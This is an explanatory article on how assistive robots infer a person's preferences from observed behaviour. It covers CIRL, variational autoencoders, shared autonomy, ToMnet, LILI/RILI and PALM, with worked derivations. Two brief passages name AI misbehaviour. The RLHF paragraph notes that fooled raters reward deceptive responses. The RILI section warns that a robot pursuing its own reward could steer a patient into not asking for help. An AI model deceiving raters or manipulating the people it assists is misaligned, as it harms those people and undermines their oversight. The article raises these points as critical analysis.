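# Inferring human preferences from observed behaviour without reward labels

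## The problem and the tools it uses

An assistive system, such as a robot arm or a piece of software, has to act on an estimate of what the person it serves wants. Engineers usually train such systems with reward labels, which are scores, ratings or comparisons that indicate how good an outcome was for the person. Inferring preferences from observed behaviour means using the person's actions in place of some or all of those labels.

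Suppose a person in a wheelchair has an itch somewhere on their right arm, which they can barely move. A robot arm on the wheelchair holds a small scratching tool. Its sensors measure the robot's joint angles, the positions of the person's joints and the contact forces, but not the itch. The person lets their forearm sink or turns it slightly towards the tool, and the robot has to infer where the itch is from those small movements alone. Nobody scores the robot on whether the tool lands in the right place.

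*Learning Representations that Enable Generalization in Assistive Tasks* (He, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) simulates this scene, with a program playing the person, to test PALM, a method that learns about a person by predicting their next action. In a real case from March 2011, Henry Evans, who has quadriplegia, used a robot to scratch his own face for the first time in ten years, according to Georgia Tech's *'Robots for Humanity' Helps Man with Quadriplegia Perform Daily Tasks* (2011). He steered it with a head tracker and could click on a camera image to show it where to reach. Without these tools, the robot would have had to guess the goal.

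Here, a goal is the outcome the person wants from the task, such as relief from an itch at one spot on the arm. A preference also includes how the robot achieves that outcome. If the robot scrapes the right spot fast and hard, it meets the goal, but the person may strongly dislike it. Behaviour is evidence of both goals and preferences, but it can mislead. For example, the person's arm may lie still because the tool has reached the itch or because the muscles are tired.

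### One shared reward, one informed player

A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation, usually with some randomness. The robot and the person each have a policy, and the person's is called the human policy. A reward is a number that measures how well things are going at a given moment. Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy by trial and error to maximize the expected total reward.

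Someone has to specify that reward, and for itch scratching, Erickson, Gangaram and colleagues (2019) did so in *Assistive Gym*, a free simulator of robot caregiving. The robot earns reward for bringing the tool close to the target, pressing there with less than 10 newtons and making small scratching motions. A second part of the reward represents the person's preferences and subtracts penalties for unwelcome behaviour. *DynaMITE-RL* (2024), which reuses the scratching task with the itch again out of the robot's sight, applies three of the seven penalties: tool speed (weight 0.25), force away from the target (0.01) and high force near it (0.05). A newer benchmark, *Assistax* (2025), also adds a weighted preference reward to the task reward, with the weights scaled to a fixed budget. The "preferences" in these simulators are therefore sensible formulas that the designers chose without patients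 supplying them.

The reward depends on the position of the itch, which is available to the simulator but not to the robot. This kind of problem can be modelled as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the world has a state that changes in response to actions, and the decision-maker receives observations that reveal only part of that state. With two decision-makers who observe different things, the model becomes a decentralised POMDP, or Dec-POMDP, which is the version that He and colleagues use. The person and the robot each have their own actions and observations but share one reward function, and the robot cannot observe the part of the state that contains the itch's location.

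An assistance game takes that hidden part out of the state and gives it a symbol. In the definition of Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, a person and an assistant act in the same environment and receive the same reward

$$R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta),$$

where $s$ is the state, $a^H$ and $a^R$ are the two players' actions, and $\theta$ stands for the reward parameters. The person knows $\theta$ from the start. The assistant has only the history of states and actions. In the wheelchair scene $\theta$ is the itchy spot; for a programming assistant it could be the tests that the finished code must pass.

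*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) sets out an early form of this game and includes an example that shows why it matters that the person is also a player. A person makes two items, each either a paperclip or a staple. A robot watches, then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the person and a staple $1-\theta$. In this case $\theta$ is 0.52, and the robot starts out treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. A person acting as though alone makes two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot can conclude only that $\theta$ is above one half, so it makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the person makes one of each instead, they give up 0.04, but a robot that takes this as a sign that they value the two almost equally makes 50 of each, worth 50. People who know that a machine is learning from them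 therefore have good reason to behave differently than they would alone.

The same paper proves that an assistance game reduces to a POMDP with a single decision-maker, which makes the problem more manageable. A general Dec-POMDP is extremely hard to solve because each player may hold private information that keeps growing, but in an assistance game the only private information is $\theta$. Some optimal pair of policies therefore depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about $\theta$, meaning the probability it gives to each possible value. Since the robot can discard the rest of the history, this is a good argument for compressing a person's past behaviour into a short summary, provided the summary preserves the information about $\theta$ that the belief would contain.

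The optimal pair of policies assumes that the person and robot can coordinate perfectly beforehand, but nobody trains patients to do this. In practice, engineers often fix a model of the human policy and train the assistant to respond to it as well as possible. If the model is wrong about how people act, the assistant learns to respond to behaviour that real people don't show.

### Recovering a reward or collecting one

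Inverse reinforcement learning looks for the reward that observed behaviour maximises. The simplest version assumes that the person is an expert who acts optimally, as if no robot were present. Many rewards usually fit the same behaviour, so the algorithm needs another principle for choosing among them, and formal results show that observation alone cannot always identify the right one. Later versions assume a noisy expert, whose probability of choosing an action rises with the exponential of its value. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (2021) studies the harder case in which the learner acts alongside the person while inferring the reward. Once the algorithm has a reward function, the robot has to maximise it on the person's behalf. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot that learns from someone's mornings that they want coffee should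 not end up wanting coffee itself.

Learning from human ratings means collecting reward labels directly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard stage in training chatbots, people judge the system's responses, developers fit a reward function to those judgements, and further training steers the assistant towards responses that score well. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that raters can be fooled into approving unhelpful responses, which rewards deception, and that scoring one response at a time discourages the assistant from asking what the person meant. In the wheelchair example, every rating would also take effort from the person whose effort the robot is supposed to save.

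### Three meanings of "without reward labels"

The phrase can describe a system in use, a system in training, or what the system contains, and these come apart.

Having no reward labels at deployment means that the assistant receives no scores once it meets a new person. PALM meets this condition. The condition is fairly weak, because a chatbot trained on ratings meets it too, but He and colleagues note that two of PALM's predecessors assumed access to a reward even at deployment.

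**Training without reward labels** means that nobody scores outcomes while the system learns. Inverse reinforcement learning from demonstrations can meet this condition. PALM does not, because the simulator's reward helps train its policy, although the predictions of a person's actions that the policy uses need no scores.

A system may have **no representation of reward at all**, meaning that nothing in it stands for how good an outcome is for the person. A program that only predicts the person's next action fits this description, but inverse reinforcement learning does not, because it produces a reward function. The limitation of having no reward is that a prediction of what someone will do doesn't indicate whether the action is good for them. A program may accurately predict that a person is about to drop a cup and still have no basis for catching it.

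The table adds AssistanceZero, the system in which Laidlaw and colleagues train an assistant to help build houses in the game Minecraft.

| Approach | Reward labels in training | Reward labels at deployment | Reward represented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse reinforcement learning | None | None | Yes, inferred from behaviour |
| Learning from ratings | Yes, from people | None needed | Yes, learned from the ratings |
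| PALM | Yes, from the simulator | None | In training |
| AssistanceZero | Yes, computed from the goal | None | Yes, a network predicts it |
| Next-action predictor alone | None | None | No |

A claim that a system learns "without reward" is therefore hard to judge until one knows which column it refers to.

### Encoder, decoder and latent code

PALM summarises a person without scores by using ideas from the variational autoencoder, which Kingma and Welling introduced and tested on images in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013). A variational autoencoder has two networks, an encoder and a decoder. In the assistive setting, the encoder turns a stretch of observed behaviour into a latent code $z$, a short list of numbers that represents what differs between people. The decoder turns the code into a prediction.

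In the original design, the decoder rebuilds the encoder's input, whereas PALM's decoder predicts the person's next action. This next-action prediction needs no manual labelling, because the action the person then takes is the correct answer. The code is too short to store the whole history (PALM's has four numbers), so training favours keeping the information that most helps the prediction.

Information that helps predict a person's movements isn't necessarily useful for helping them. In Erickson and colleagues' simulator, some people have a tremor that shifts their joints by up to 20 degrees. The size of the tremor differs from person to person, and knowing it would make the next movement much easier to predict. A code could therefore use much of its capacity to represent the tremor, leaving little for the itch.

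The training objective comes out of a short derivation. Write $x$ for a piece of data. The model supposes that a code $z$ comes first, drawn from a standard bell curve $p(z)$ with mean 0 and variance 1 in each dimension, and that the decoder then produces the data with probability $p(x|z)$. Good parameters make the observed data probable, which means a high value of

$$\log p(x) = \log \int p(x|z)\,p(z)\,dz.$$

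With a neural network inside the integral, nobody can compute this exactly. Kingma and Welling therefore bring in the encoder, $q(z|x)$, a distribution over the codes that might have produced $x$. Since $p(x) = p(x,z)/p(z|x)$ for every $z$, averaging over the encoder's codes leaves $\log p(x)$ unchanged. Adding and subtracting $\log q(z|x)$ then gives

$$\log p(x) = \mathbb{E}_q\big[\log p(x,z) - \log q(z|x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_q\big[\log q(z|x) - \log p(z|x)\big].$$

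The last term is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two match. Here it measures the encoder's error, which is just as hard to compute as the integral. Dropping it leaves something that can only be too low. Splitting $p(x,z)$ into $p(x|z)\,p(z)$ then produces the objective:

$$\log p(x) \ge \mathbb{E}_q\big[\log p(x|z)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

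Training pushes the right-hand side up. The first part is the reconstruction term and rewards a decoder that recovers the data from the code. The second is the KL term, a penalty on codes that stray from the standard bell curve. If the decoder's errors follow a bell curve of fixed variance $s^2$, maximising the bound is the same as minimising

$$\|x - f(z)\|^2 + 2s^2\,\mathrm{KL},$$

where $f(z)$ is the decoder's output. PALM's loss has this shape, with the next action in place of $x$ and a weight that its designers choose in place of $2s^2$.

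For each number $j$ in the code, the encoder gives a mean $\mu_j$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_j$, and training samples $z_j = \mu_j + \sigma_j\epsilon_j$ with $\epsilon_j$ drawn from the standard bell curve. Keeping the randomness in $\epsilon_j$ lets the training algorithm calculate how a small change in $\mu_j$ or $\sigma_j$ would alter the error. The KL term needs no sampling at all. Under $q$, the average of $\log q$ is $-\tfrac12\sum_j(\ln 2\pi + 1 + \ln\sigma_j^2)$ and the average of $\log p$ is $-\tfrac12\sum_j(\ln 2\pi + \mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2)$. Subtract the second from the first and

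$$\mathrm{KL} = \tfrac12 \sum_j \left(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma_j^2\right).$$

A code number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 incurs no penalty. Moving its mean to 2 incurs a penalty of 2 units, and keeping the mean at 0 but narrowing the standard deviation to 0.1 incurs about 1.8. The penalty therefore increases when the encoder places people far apart and when it locates each person precisely.

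### What the penalty does, and how its weight goes wrong

Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, compare each number in the code to a noisy channel. The KL term sets an upper limit on the information that gets through, so none does when the term is zero. Lowering the KL term makes the codes of different data points overlap, and the decoder then sometimes confuses one point with another. This adds the least reconstruction error when the points are similar, so training tends to put similar points near each other. This is useful for an assistant because a new person whose movements resemble those of people in the training set should receive a code near theirs, and help that suited them may also suit the new person.

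If the weight on the KL term is too small, the codes barely overlap and nothing keeps similar people's codes close together. Mathieu, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *Disentangling Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders*, liken the result to a lookup table in which each data point has its own entry and the distance between entries is meaningless. *Tackling Over-pruning in Variational Autoencoders* (2017) shows this problem in a model of handwritten digits. As the weight went from 1 down to 0.2, the model still copied the digits well but generated new ones poorly, because it had learned only the regions of code space near its training examples. A caregiving robot with such a code could do very well with the people it was trained on and then meet a patient whose code fell outside the regions it had learned.

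Too large a weight causes the opposite failure, posterior collapse. The encoder gives every input the same code distribution, the standard bell curve, and the decoder learns to ignore the code. Under squared error, its best prediction is then the average of the data. In the wheelchair example, people with an itchy wrist and people with an itchy shoulder would get the same forecast, and the code could not be used to tell them apart.

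*Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derives the point at which this happens when the decoder's noise is Gaussian. With an extra weight $\beta$ on the KL term, collapse sets in once $\beta s^2$ exceeds the largest variance of the data in any direction. When the assumed noise is larger than the real variation in the data, the model treats that variation as noise. On small greyscale versions of the CIFAR-10 photographs, the predicted threshold for $s^2$ was 23.78, and the KL term fell to zero there. The formula covers models that reconstruct their own input, so for a next-action predictor it is only a guide to what to expect.

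Collapse can also happen in individual dimensions of the code. *λ-VAE* (2026) lists the signs as almost no KL in individual dimensions and few dimensions still active. It identifies one cause: within each dimension, the decoder's use of the code competes with the KL term, which pushes $\sigma_j$ back to 1. The dimension becomes inactive when the decoder's influence is far weaker.

Strong decoders are especially prone to ignoring the code. *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space* (2015), whose recurrent design PALM follows, describes text models in which this happened and the KL term settled at zero. The remedy was to start training with a KL weight of zero and raise it gradually, so that the code was already useful when the penalty took effect. PALM's decoder is less able to ignore the code, because the code is its only input. Even so, no single KL weight suits every model. The standard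 weight of 1 was too low for Burgess and colleagues, who got a fragmented code for simple images, but too high for the sentence model at the start of training.

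## Earlier systems: inferring a partner from known goals, rewards or actions

Before PALM appeared in 2022, researchers had built systems that infer what a partner wants or is about to do. Some started from a list of the partner's possible goals, others received a score after every attempt, and one learned from recorded actions alone. Whether any of them could help the person in the wheelchair depends on what its designers had to supply.

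### A belief over listed goals

Assistive robot arms are awkward to control because a typical arm has seven joints and a joystick has only two axes. The user has to keep switching modes. One mode moves a fork held by the arm across the table, another raises and turns it, and a third tilts it. In shared autonomy, the user steers while the robot estimates where they want the arm to go and adds some motion in that direction.

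Jeon, Losey and Sadigh (2020), in *Shared Autonomy with Learned Latent Actions*, designed such a system for eating. Their robot starts with a complete list of goals and their positions, for example the plates on a table. Its belief gives each goal $g$ a probability $b(g)$. Each joystick input $u$ in state $s$ changes the belief by Bayes' rule:

$$b_{t+1}(g) \propto P(u_t \mid s_t, g)\, b_t(g).$$

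The first factor is the probability that a person who wanted $g$ would make that input, and the second is the probability the robot assigned to $g$ before the input. The robot then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

One of the test scenes has two coffee cups in front of the arm. Suppose the robot starts by giving each cup a 0.5 probability of being the one the person wants. Suppose also (the percentages are invented) that a person who wants the left cup pushes left 80% of the time, and a person who wants the right cup pushes left 30% of the time, by mistake or to avoid an obstacle. If the person pushes left, the left cup gets 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 and the right cup gets 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. Dividing both by their sum, 0.55, gives probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. A second push to the left raises the left cup's probability to 0.88. If the person then pushes right, it drops to 0.67.

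The belief sets the direction of the help. The arm's motion is

$$a = (1-\alpha)\,a_h + \alpha \sum_g b(g)\,(g - s),$$

where $a_h$ is the motion the person commands and $\alpha$ is the robot's share of the control. If the gripper sits midway between cups 60 cm apart, the two pulls cancel before the first push. After that push the sum points about 14 cm to the left, and after the second about 23 cm.

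Jeon and colleagues also work out how close this brings the arm to the true goal $g^*$. Let $e = g^* - s$ be the remaining error, and give person and robot equal shares. The pull towards $g^*$ has size $b(g^*)\|e\|$. In the worst case everything else pushes the opposite way. The person's command has at most some size $\sigma_h$, and the pulls towards the other goals add up to at most $(1-b(g^*))\,\sigma_r$, where $\sigma_r$ is the distance to the furthest of them. The error therefore has to shrink as long as

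$$b(g^*)\,\|e\| > \sigma_h + (1-b(g^*))\,\sigma_r.$$

Once the robot is certain of a goal, the arm ends up within $\sigma_h$ of it even if the person handles the joystick badly. But if the robot is certain of the wrong goal, it holds the arm there just as firmly.

### From joystick to arm motion

The person's command $a_h$ comes out of a decoder, which Losey, Srinivasan and colleagues (2019), in *Controlling Assistive Robots with Learned Latent Actions*, developed to get rid of the modes. Somebody first guides the arm by hand through tasks such as pouring, and the robot records its state $s$ and its joint motion $a$ at each moment. An encoder compresses each pair into two numbers, $z$. The decoder $\phi$ rebuilds the motion from $z$ and the state, and training minimises

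$$\|a - \phi(z, s)\|^2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL},$$

with $\lambda$ below 1 to avoid posterior collapse. In use the encoder drops out and the two joystick axes supply $z$ directly. On a robot that has learned to pour, one axis might slide the cup level across the table while the other tilts it.

The decoder needs the state because the same push should mean different things in different states. Pushing down can mean "pour" when the gripper holds a glass, but not when the gripper is empty. In a simulation where a five-jointed arm traced a wave, a variational autoencoder without the state reconstructed motions no better than a simple linear method. Giving its decoder the state cut the error to about 4% of what it was without the state.

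This $z$ represents something the robot does, which the person chooses anew at each moment, whereas PALM's $z$ represents something about the person that the robot has to infer.

Jeon and colleagues also give the decoder the robot's belief about the goal. While the belief is spread over several plates, the joystick mostly selects a plate. Once the robot is confident, the same joystick movements control how the fork cuts, stabs or scoops. The robot thus infers the goal but leaves the preference for how to reach it to the person. At first, this made the problem of the wrong goal worse. Simulated users who headed for one cup and then wanted the other got stuck because, once the robot was confident, the joystick could no longer produce any motion towards the second cup. Jeon and colleagues fixed this with an extra training term that rewards decoders for keeping motions towards every goal available.

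In an eating study with ten able-bodied students, combining the decoder with goal inference was faster than using either alone, after 20 minutes of demonstrations. Losey, Jeon and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Latent Actions to Control Assistive Robots*, then tried the combination with two men, aged 28 and 42, who need help with eating and have used robot arms for years. Because of the pandemic, they steered the robot from home over a video link. Stabbing a marshmallow, scooping it through icing and dipping it in sprinkles took each of them more than five minutes with the usual control method and less than two with the new one. Both said the new one was easier. Two participants are very few, but testing with a system's intended users is rare in this literature.

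In the 2019 study, eleven people made a mock apple pie faster with the decoder than with ordinary controls, but they showed no clear preference for it, and some missed the freedom to steer the arm themselves. One participant accidentally turned the arm upside down while pouring flour and couldn't turn it back, because the decoder behaved erratically in positions that no demonstration had covered.

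Nobody has to score anything in this design, in training or in use, but the robot needs a list of possible goals. Plates and cups are fairly easy for a camera to find, but an itch is invisible and could be anywhere on the arm. An engineer could treat fifty spots on the skin as goals, but the robot would then need $P(u \mid s, g)$ for every spot, which means knowing how this particular person moves when the itch is there. Jeon and colleagues simulated their users with a formula that makes inputs less likely the further they leave the robot arm from its target, but a formula for the small movements of a weak forearm is much harder to write.

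### Learning to predict an agent from its past

In psychology, theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs and desires to others. *Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) introduced ToMnet, a system that learns from data to predict what agents will do next as they move through small mazes. The agents are all programs, and ToMnet receives their moves but never their rewards.

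It has three networks. The first reads an agent's past episodes and turns them into a short code for its character. A second summarises the current episode up to now. The third takes both summaries and the present state of the maze, and gives a probability for each of five actions: up, down, left, right and stay. The training loss is

$$-\log \hat\pi(a_t \mid x_t, e_{\text{char}}, e_{\text{mental}}),$$

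where $x_t$ is the maze, $e_{\text{char}}$ and $e_{\text{mental}}$ are the two summaries, and $a_t$ is the action the agent really took. This is next-action prediction. In most experiments ToMnet also had to predict which object the agent would pick up and which squares it would visit.

The simplest agents chose each action with fixed odds that differed from one agent to the next. After training on 1,000 of them, ToMnet made predictions about new agents that were close to the exact Bayesian answer. The network had in effect learned to update a belief, as in the example with the cups, though nobody had specified the goals or the probabilities.

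The next mazes contained four coloured objects, and each agent had a favourite. When Rabinowitz and colleagues limited the character code to two numbers, the codes grouped the agents by favourite object, even when ToMnet had to predict only the next action. This is good evidence for the idea behind PALM, although it comes from a world in which an agent's favourite object explains almost everything it does. A variation made the inference harder by giving a fifth of the agents a high penalty for every step. If an agent walked a long way to the orange object, ToMnet predicted that it would do so again from any starting point. If the agent took the nearest object, ToMnet's prediction was less certain, since the agent might have preferred that object or might just have been avoiding a longer walk.

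The hardest agents were neural networks trained by reinforcement learning. Some were blind, some saw only nearby squares and had no memory, and some had both sight and memory. ToMnet was trained on 120 of these agents and tested on 120 new ones. Its average loss on the new agents was 1.12 with neither summary, 0.86 with the character code, and 0.73 with both summaries. Guessing evenly among five actions would give a loss of $\ln 5$, or 1.61. The typical probability that ToMnet gave to the true action rose from 33% with neither summary to 48% with both. When the experimenters swapped in the character codes of other agents, the loss rose to 1.69, which shows that the network relied on the code.

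Rabinowitz and colleagues could hardly make out any structure in the code when its eight numbers were unrestricted. They then added a variational bottleneck, which puts a KL penalty on the code, and gradually raised the penalty's weight from 0 to 0.01 over 500,000 training steps. Four of the eight numbers in the character code still collapsed. Of the other four, two showed the kind of agent and two showed its favourite object. The codes even separated the agents without memory into those that followed walls clockwise and those that went anticlockwise, a difference the researchers hadn't known about.

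For the blind agents, the encoder's numbers for the favourite object stayed at the standard normal distribution. An agent that can't see the objects never shows which one it wants, so no encoder can infer this from its behaviour. Similarly, a robot couldn't infer what a patient wants by watching them if the patient cannot move at all.

Rabinowitz and colleagues also ran a version of the Sally-Anne test, in which a child has to predict where someone will look for an object that was moved without their knowledge. In the maze, the agent's favourite object sometimes changed places while the agent was too far away to see it. ToMnet received the whole maze as input, yet it predicted that the agent would head for the old location, even when its training data contained no such swaps. False beliefs matter when inferring goals from behaviour, because a person who reaches into an empty cupboard may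 still want the cup that used to be there.

However, ToMnet only processes observations and has no component for choosing helpful actions. *ToMCAT* (2025) later applied the design to agents that work in teams, using a single model to predict several kinds of teammate.

### LILI: a code trained on states and rewards

*Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction* (Xie, Losey and colleagues, 2020) presents LILI (Learning and Influencing Latent Intent), a method in which a robot learns a code for its partner's strategy and acts on it. The method is for partners who meet the robot repeatedly and change their approach between meetings. In the paper's example, a driver slows down behind an autonomous car that brakes for no apparent reason, and the next day drives around it.

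Here $z$ stands for the partner's strategy in the coming round. The encoder computes it from $\tau$, the robot's record of its own states, actions and rewards in the round before. A decoder then has to predict the robot's next state and its reward at every step of the new round, so training maximises

$$\sum_i \sum_t \log p\big(s^i_{t+1}, r^i_t \mid s^i_t, a^i_t, z^i\big), \qquad z^i = \text{encoder}(\tau^{i-1}).$$

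The code has eight numbers and carries no KL penalty. The training loop goes as follows:

1. The robot plays a round with a policy that takes both the state and $z$ as inputs, and stores the record.
2. The program draws pairs of consecutive rounds from the store. It encodes the first of each pair, predicts the states and rewards of the second, and adjusts encoder and decoder to reduce the error.
3. Reinforcement learning improves the policy on the same data. The critic, a network that estimates future reward, also passes its errors back to the encoder.
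4. The encoder turns the latest round into a new $z$, and the robot plays again.

Step 3 encourages the robot to influence its partner. The policy maximises reward over all future rounds, so it can gain from ending one round in a way that makes the partner easier to deal with in the next. In a simulated chase, the robot pursues an unseen target on a circle. The target moves 0.2 radians clockwise if the robot finishes a round inside the circle, and the same distance anticlockwise if it finishes outside. A version of LILI that maximised only the current round's reward learned to reach the target accurately. The full version learned to overshoot and undershoot, which kept the target moving back and forth near the robot's starting point. Its average reward was −0.72, compared with −0.54 for a robot that could see the target and about −5.0 for soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard learning algorithm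 without a code.

In that chase, only the reward reveals the target's location. The robot's own movements don't depend on where the target is, so a decoder that predicted only states would not train the code to represent that location.

Xie and colleagues also had two real robot arms play air hockey. The striker always aimed away from where the blocker had last stopped the puck. A blocker that moved at random stopped 18% of shots. SAC learned to guard one half of the table and reached 44%, while LILI reached 91% over its last 100 rounds. Blocks on the left earned a bonus, and LILI drew 41% of the shots to that side, compared with a third if the shots had been spread evenly.

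In a much smaller test with a person, one expert player took 40 shots at each of two blockers. SAC stopped 18, and a version of LILI not trained to influence its opponent stopped 29. The full version had learned to block with the edge of its paddle, which failed against a human's less regular shots. Xie and colleagues had planned a study with more than ten players, but pandemic restrictions on the laboratory prevented it. Their results therefore show LILI influencing programmed opponents, but not people.

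### RILI: partners who respond differently

LILI assumes that every partner reacts to the robot by the same rule. *RILI* (Robustly Influencing Latent Intent; Parekh, Habibian and Losey, 2022) dropped that assumption. Its encoder takes in the last four rounds, which is enough history to tell one rule of reaction from another, and outputs ten numbers. Its decoder predicts only the reward at each step of a round, given the robot's states and actions in that round.

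The robot first practises with several simulated partners, who may replace one another without notice. When a new partner arrives, a variant called RILI-Transfer freezes the policy and keeps training the encoder and decoder on that partner's rounds. This test-time adaptation relies on rewards. The robot then predicts the total reward each of a few dozen stored behaviours would earn with this partner, and carries out the one with the highest prediction. It can adapt quickly because it only has to learn how the partner reacts, but it can't do anything it didn't learn with earlier partners.

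Eighteen people tested this by building towers with a robot. The robot pushed four coloured blocks across a table, leaving some closer to the participant than others, and the participant stacked them. The robot's reward ranged from −800, when no block was in the intended place, to 0 for the intended tower. Each person built 35 towers, working with either RILI-Transfer or SILI, an extension of LILI that steers partners towards a stable strategy. RILI-Transfer got clearly higher rewards over the last five towers, including with people who stacked from the ends inwards, a rule that was not in its training. SILI tended to put all the blocks at about the same distance, so people stacked them at random.

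This is better evidence than data from a single hockey player, but it has limits. Parekh and colleagues told participants which stacking rule to follow because they feared that everyone would otherwise build from the bottom up. Only six people used each rule, and those six were split between the two algorithms.

The participants also never learned which tower the robot was rewarded for, and RILI succeeded when they built it anyway. In an assistance game, the robot and the person share a reward, so influencing the person raises the robot's reward only if it serves what the person wants. LILI and RILI lack that protection because the reward is the robot's own. The same method could lead a patient to hold still for the scratching tool, or to stop asking for something that lowers the robot's reward.

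### What a new user cannot supply

Both systems need a score for as long as they run, even after all training stops, because rewards are part of the record that the encoder reads. A later paper on RILI, *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans* (2022), keeps the same inputs. The score is easy to get in air hockey, where anyone can see whether the blocker stopped the puck, and in tower building, where the finished tower can be compared with the intended one. But no sensor measures relief from an itch, and Erickson and colleagues' reward formula doesn't help because it needs the position of the itch. When He and colleagues later compared LILI and RILI with PALM, they could supply the score only because their patients were simulated.

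Shared autonomy works without the score but needs the list of goals. Rabinowitz and colleagues predicted an agent's next action without either, but they left it to future work to put such a predictor inside an agent that acts.

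## How PALM learns a person's needs by predicting the next action

PALM (Prediction-based Assistive Latent eMbedding) adds a next-action predictor to an assistive robot. In December 2022, He and colleagues presented it at the Conference on Robot Learning. The predictor learns a four-number code by predicting the person's next movement, and the robot uses this code as an extra input when choosing its own action. With a new patient, PALM needs neither the list of goals used in shared autonomy nor the running score used by LILI and RILI.

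### From four time steps to four numbers

At each time step $t$, the robot receives an observation $o_t^R$ (joint positions and contact forces) and records the person's action $a_t^H$. He and colleagues define this action as the change in the person's pose, in spatial coordinates, which an external tracker can follow. If the wrist drops 2 cm between two steps, that displacement is part of the action. A simulator could use the torque in each joint instead, but the robot cannot measure a real patient's torques from outside.

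The encoder reads a sliding window of four steps. Each step is represented by one vector that joins the observation, the person's action and the robot's action. Zeros stand in for the current step's two actions, which haven't happened yet. A recurrent network with six layers reads the vectors in order, and two linear layers turn its final hidden state into four means and four standard deviations. The code $z_t$ is a sample from the normal distributions they define. At the next step the window moves forward by one and the encoder starts again, so older events drop out of the code unless they have left a trace, such as an arm that is still raised.

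Two networks use the code. The decoder, with three layers and a hidden size of 12, turns it into a prediction of the person's next action. The policy, with a hidden size of 100, combines it with the current observation to choose the robot's action:

$$a_t^R = \pi_R(o_t^R, z_t).$$

PALM's decoder doesn't receive the observation, so the code has to contain everything the prediction needs. If the next movement depends on how high the arm already is, some of the code's four numbers have to encode that height, even though the policy receives it anyway. In ToMnet, the maze predictor of Rabinowitz and colleagues, the prediction network also received the current state of the maze, so the character code only had to contain what distinguished one agent from another.

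### The prediction loss

Write $\mathcal{E}_\theta$ for the encoder with weights $\theta$, $\mathcal{D}_\phi$ for the decoder with weights $\phi$, and $\tau$ for the window. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} = \|\mathcal{D}_\phi(z) - a^H_{\text{next}}\|^2 + c_{\text{KL}}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathcal{E}_\theta(z;\tau)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\big),$$

where $c_{\text{KL}}$ is the weight on the KL term and $\mathcal{N}(0, I)$ is the standard bell curve.

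The paper is inconsistent about which action is "next". The target is $a_t^H$ in the text but $a_{t+1}^H$ in the equation. The sensible reading is $a_t^H$, because it is the first action left out of the window and the training pseudocode stores it alongside the window.

Suppose the decoder predicts a movement of (0.2, 0.1) and the person actually moves by (0.3, −0.1). The squared error is $0.1^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.05$. To keep the sum short, suppose the code has only one number, with mean $\mu = 1$ and standard deviation $\sigma = 0.5$. Its KL term is

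$$\tfrac12\left(1 + 0.25 - 1 - \ln 0.25\right) = 0.818.$$

With $c_{\text{KL}} = 0.1$ the penalty is 0.082, and the whole loss is 0.05 + 0.082 = 0.132.

Posterior collapse would avoid that penalty, so using the code lowers the total loss only if it reduces the squared error by more than 0.082 on average. The units of movement therefore matter. If a rebuilt PALM measured movement in metres and the hand moved about 1 cm per step, a decoder that always predicted no movement would have an error of only 0.0001. No code could reduce that error by 0.082, so collapse would give the lowest loss. The threshold that Li and colleagues derived also depends on the units. A weight of 0.1 corresponds to a variance of 0.05, so the encoder would keep using the code only if the movements had a standard deviation above about 0.22 units in some direction. The threshold is only a guide here, but it is a good reason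 to rescale the movements before choosing $c_{\text{KL}}$.

### Training with the reward and the itch in view

The people whose actions PALM learns to predict are simulated. To create them, He and colleagues start from the simulator and reward formula of Erickson and colleagues and train a simulated person and a robot together with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). PPO is a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that changes a policy in small steps towards actions that earned more reward than expected. The person and the robot take turns learning, and both policies receive the itch's location as an input at this stage.

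The simulated people differ in where they itch and in how heavily their effort is penalised, with weights of 3, 3.5 and 4 in the scratching task. The printed objective adds the penalty term, but the term must reduce the reward to discourage effort. Under higher penalties, they made smaller, steadier movements. They were more likely to hold the itchy spot out to the robot and less likely to swing the arm and scratch it themselves.

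He and colleagues then freeze the simulated people. They keep the robot policies that learned alongside them as experts, and train a new robot that cannot see the itch. The training loop goes as follows:

1. The program draws a simulated person, and the new robot assists for an episode of 100 steps, computing a fresh code at every step. The program stores each window, what the person and the robot did, and what the expert would have done in the same situation.
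2. After 19,200 steps, or 192 episodes, it divides the data into 20 batches and uses each batch 30 times to adjust the encoder, decoder and policy together.
3. It discards nothing from the networks, collects new episodes with the improved robot, and repeats the cycle 200 times, which comes to 3.84 million steps.

The adjustments in step 2 reduce a weighted sum of three losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PALM}} = 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}} + 1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{BC}}.$$

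The PPO loss improves the policy on the task reward. The last loss is behaviour cloning, which trains the robot to imitate an expert: $\mathcal{L}_{\text{BC}} = \sum_t \|a_t^{\text{exp}} - a_t^R\|^2$, where $a_t^{\text{exp}}$ is the expert's action. The expert provides actions for situations that the new robot has reached by itself, including its mistakes, so the robot also learns how to recover from them. The weights on the losses don't show how much each loss matters, because the losses have different scales. However, He and colleagues report that training with many different people was unstable and that imitation was essential for itch scratching.

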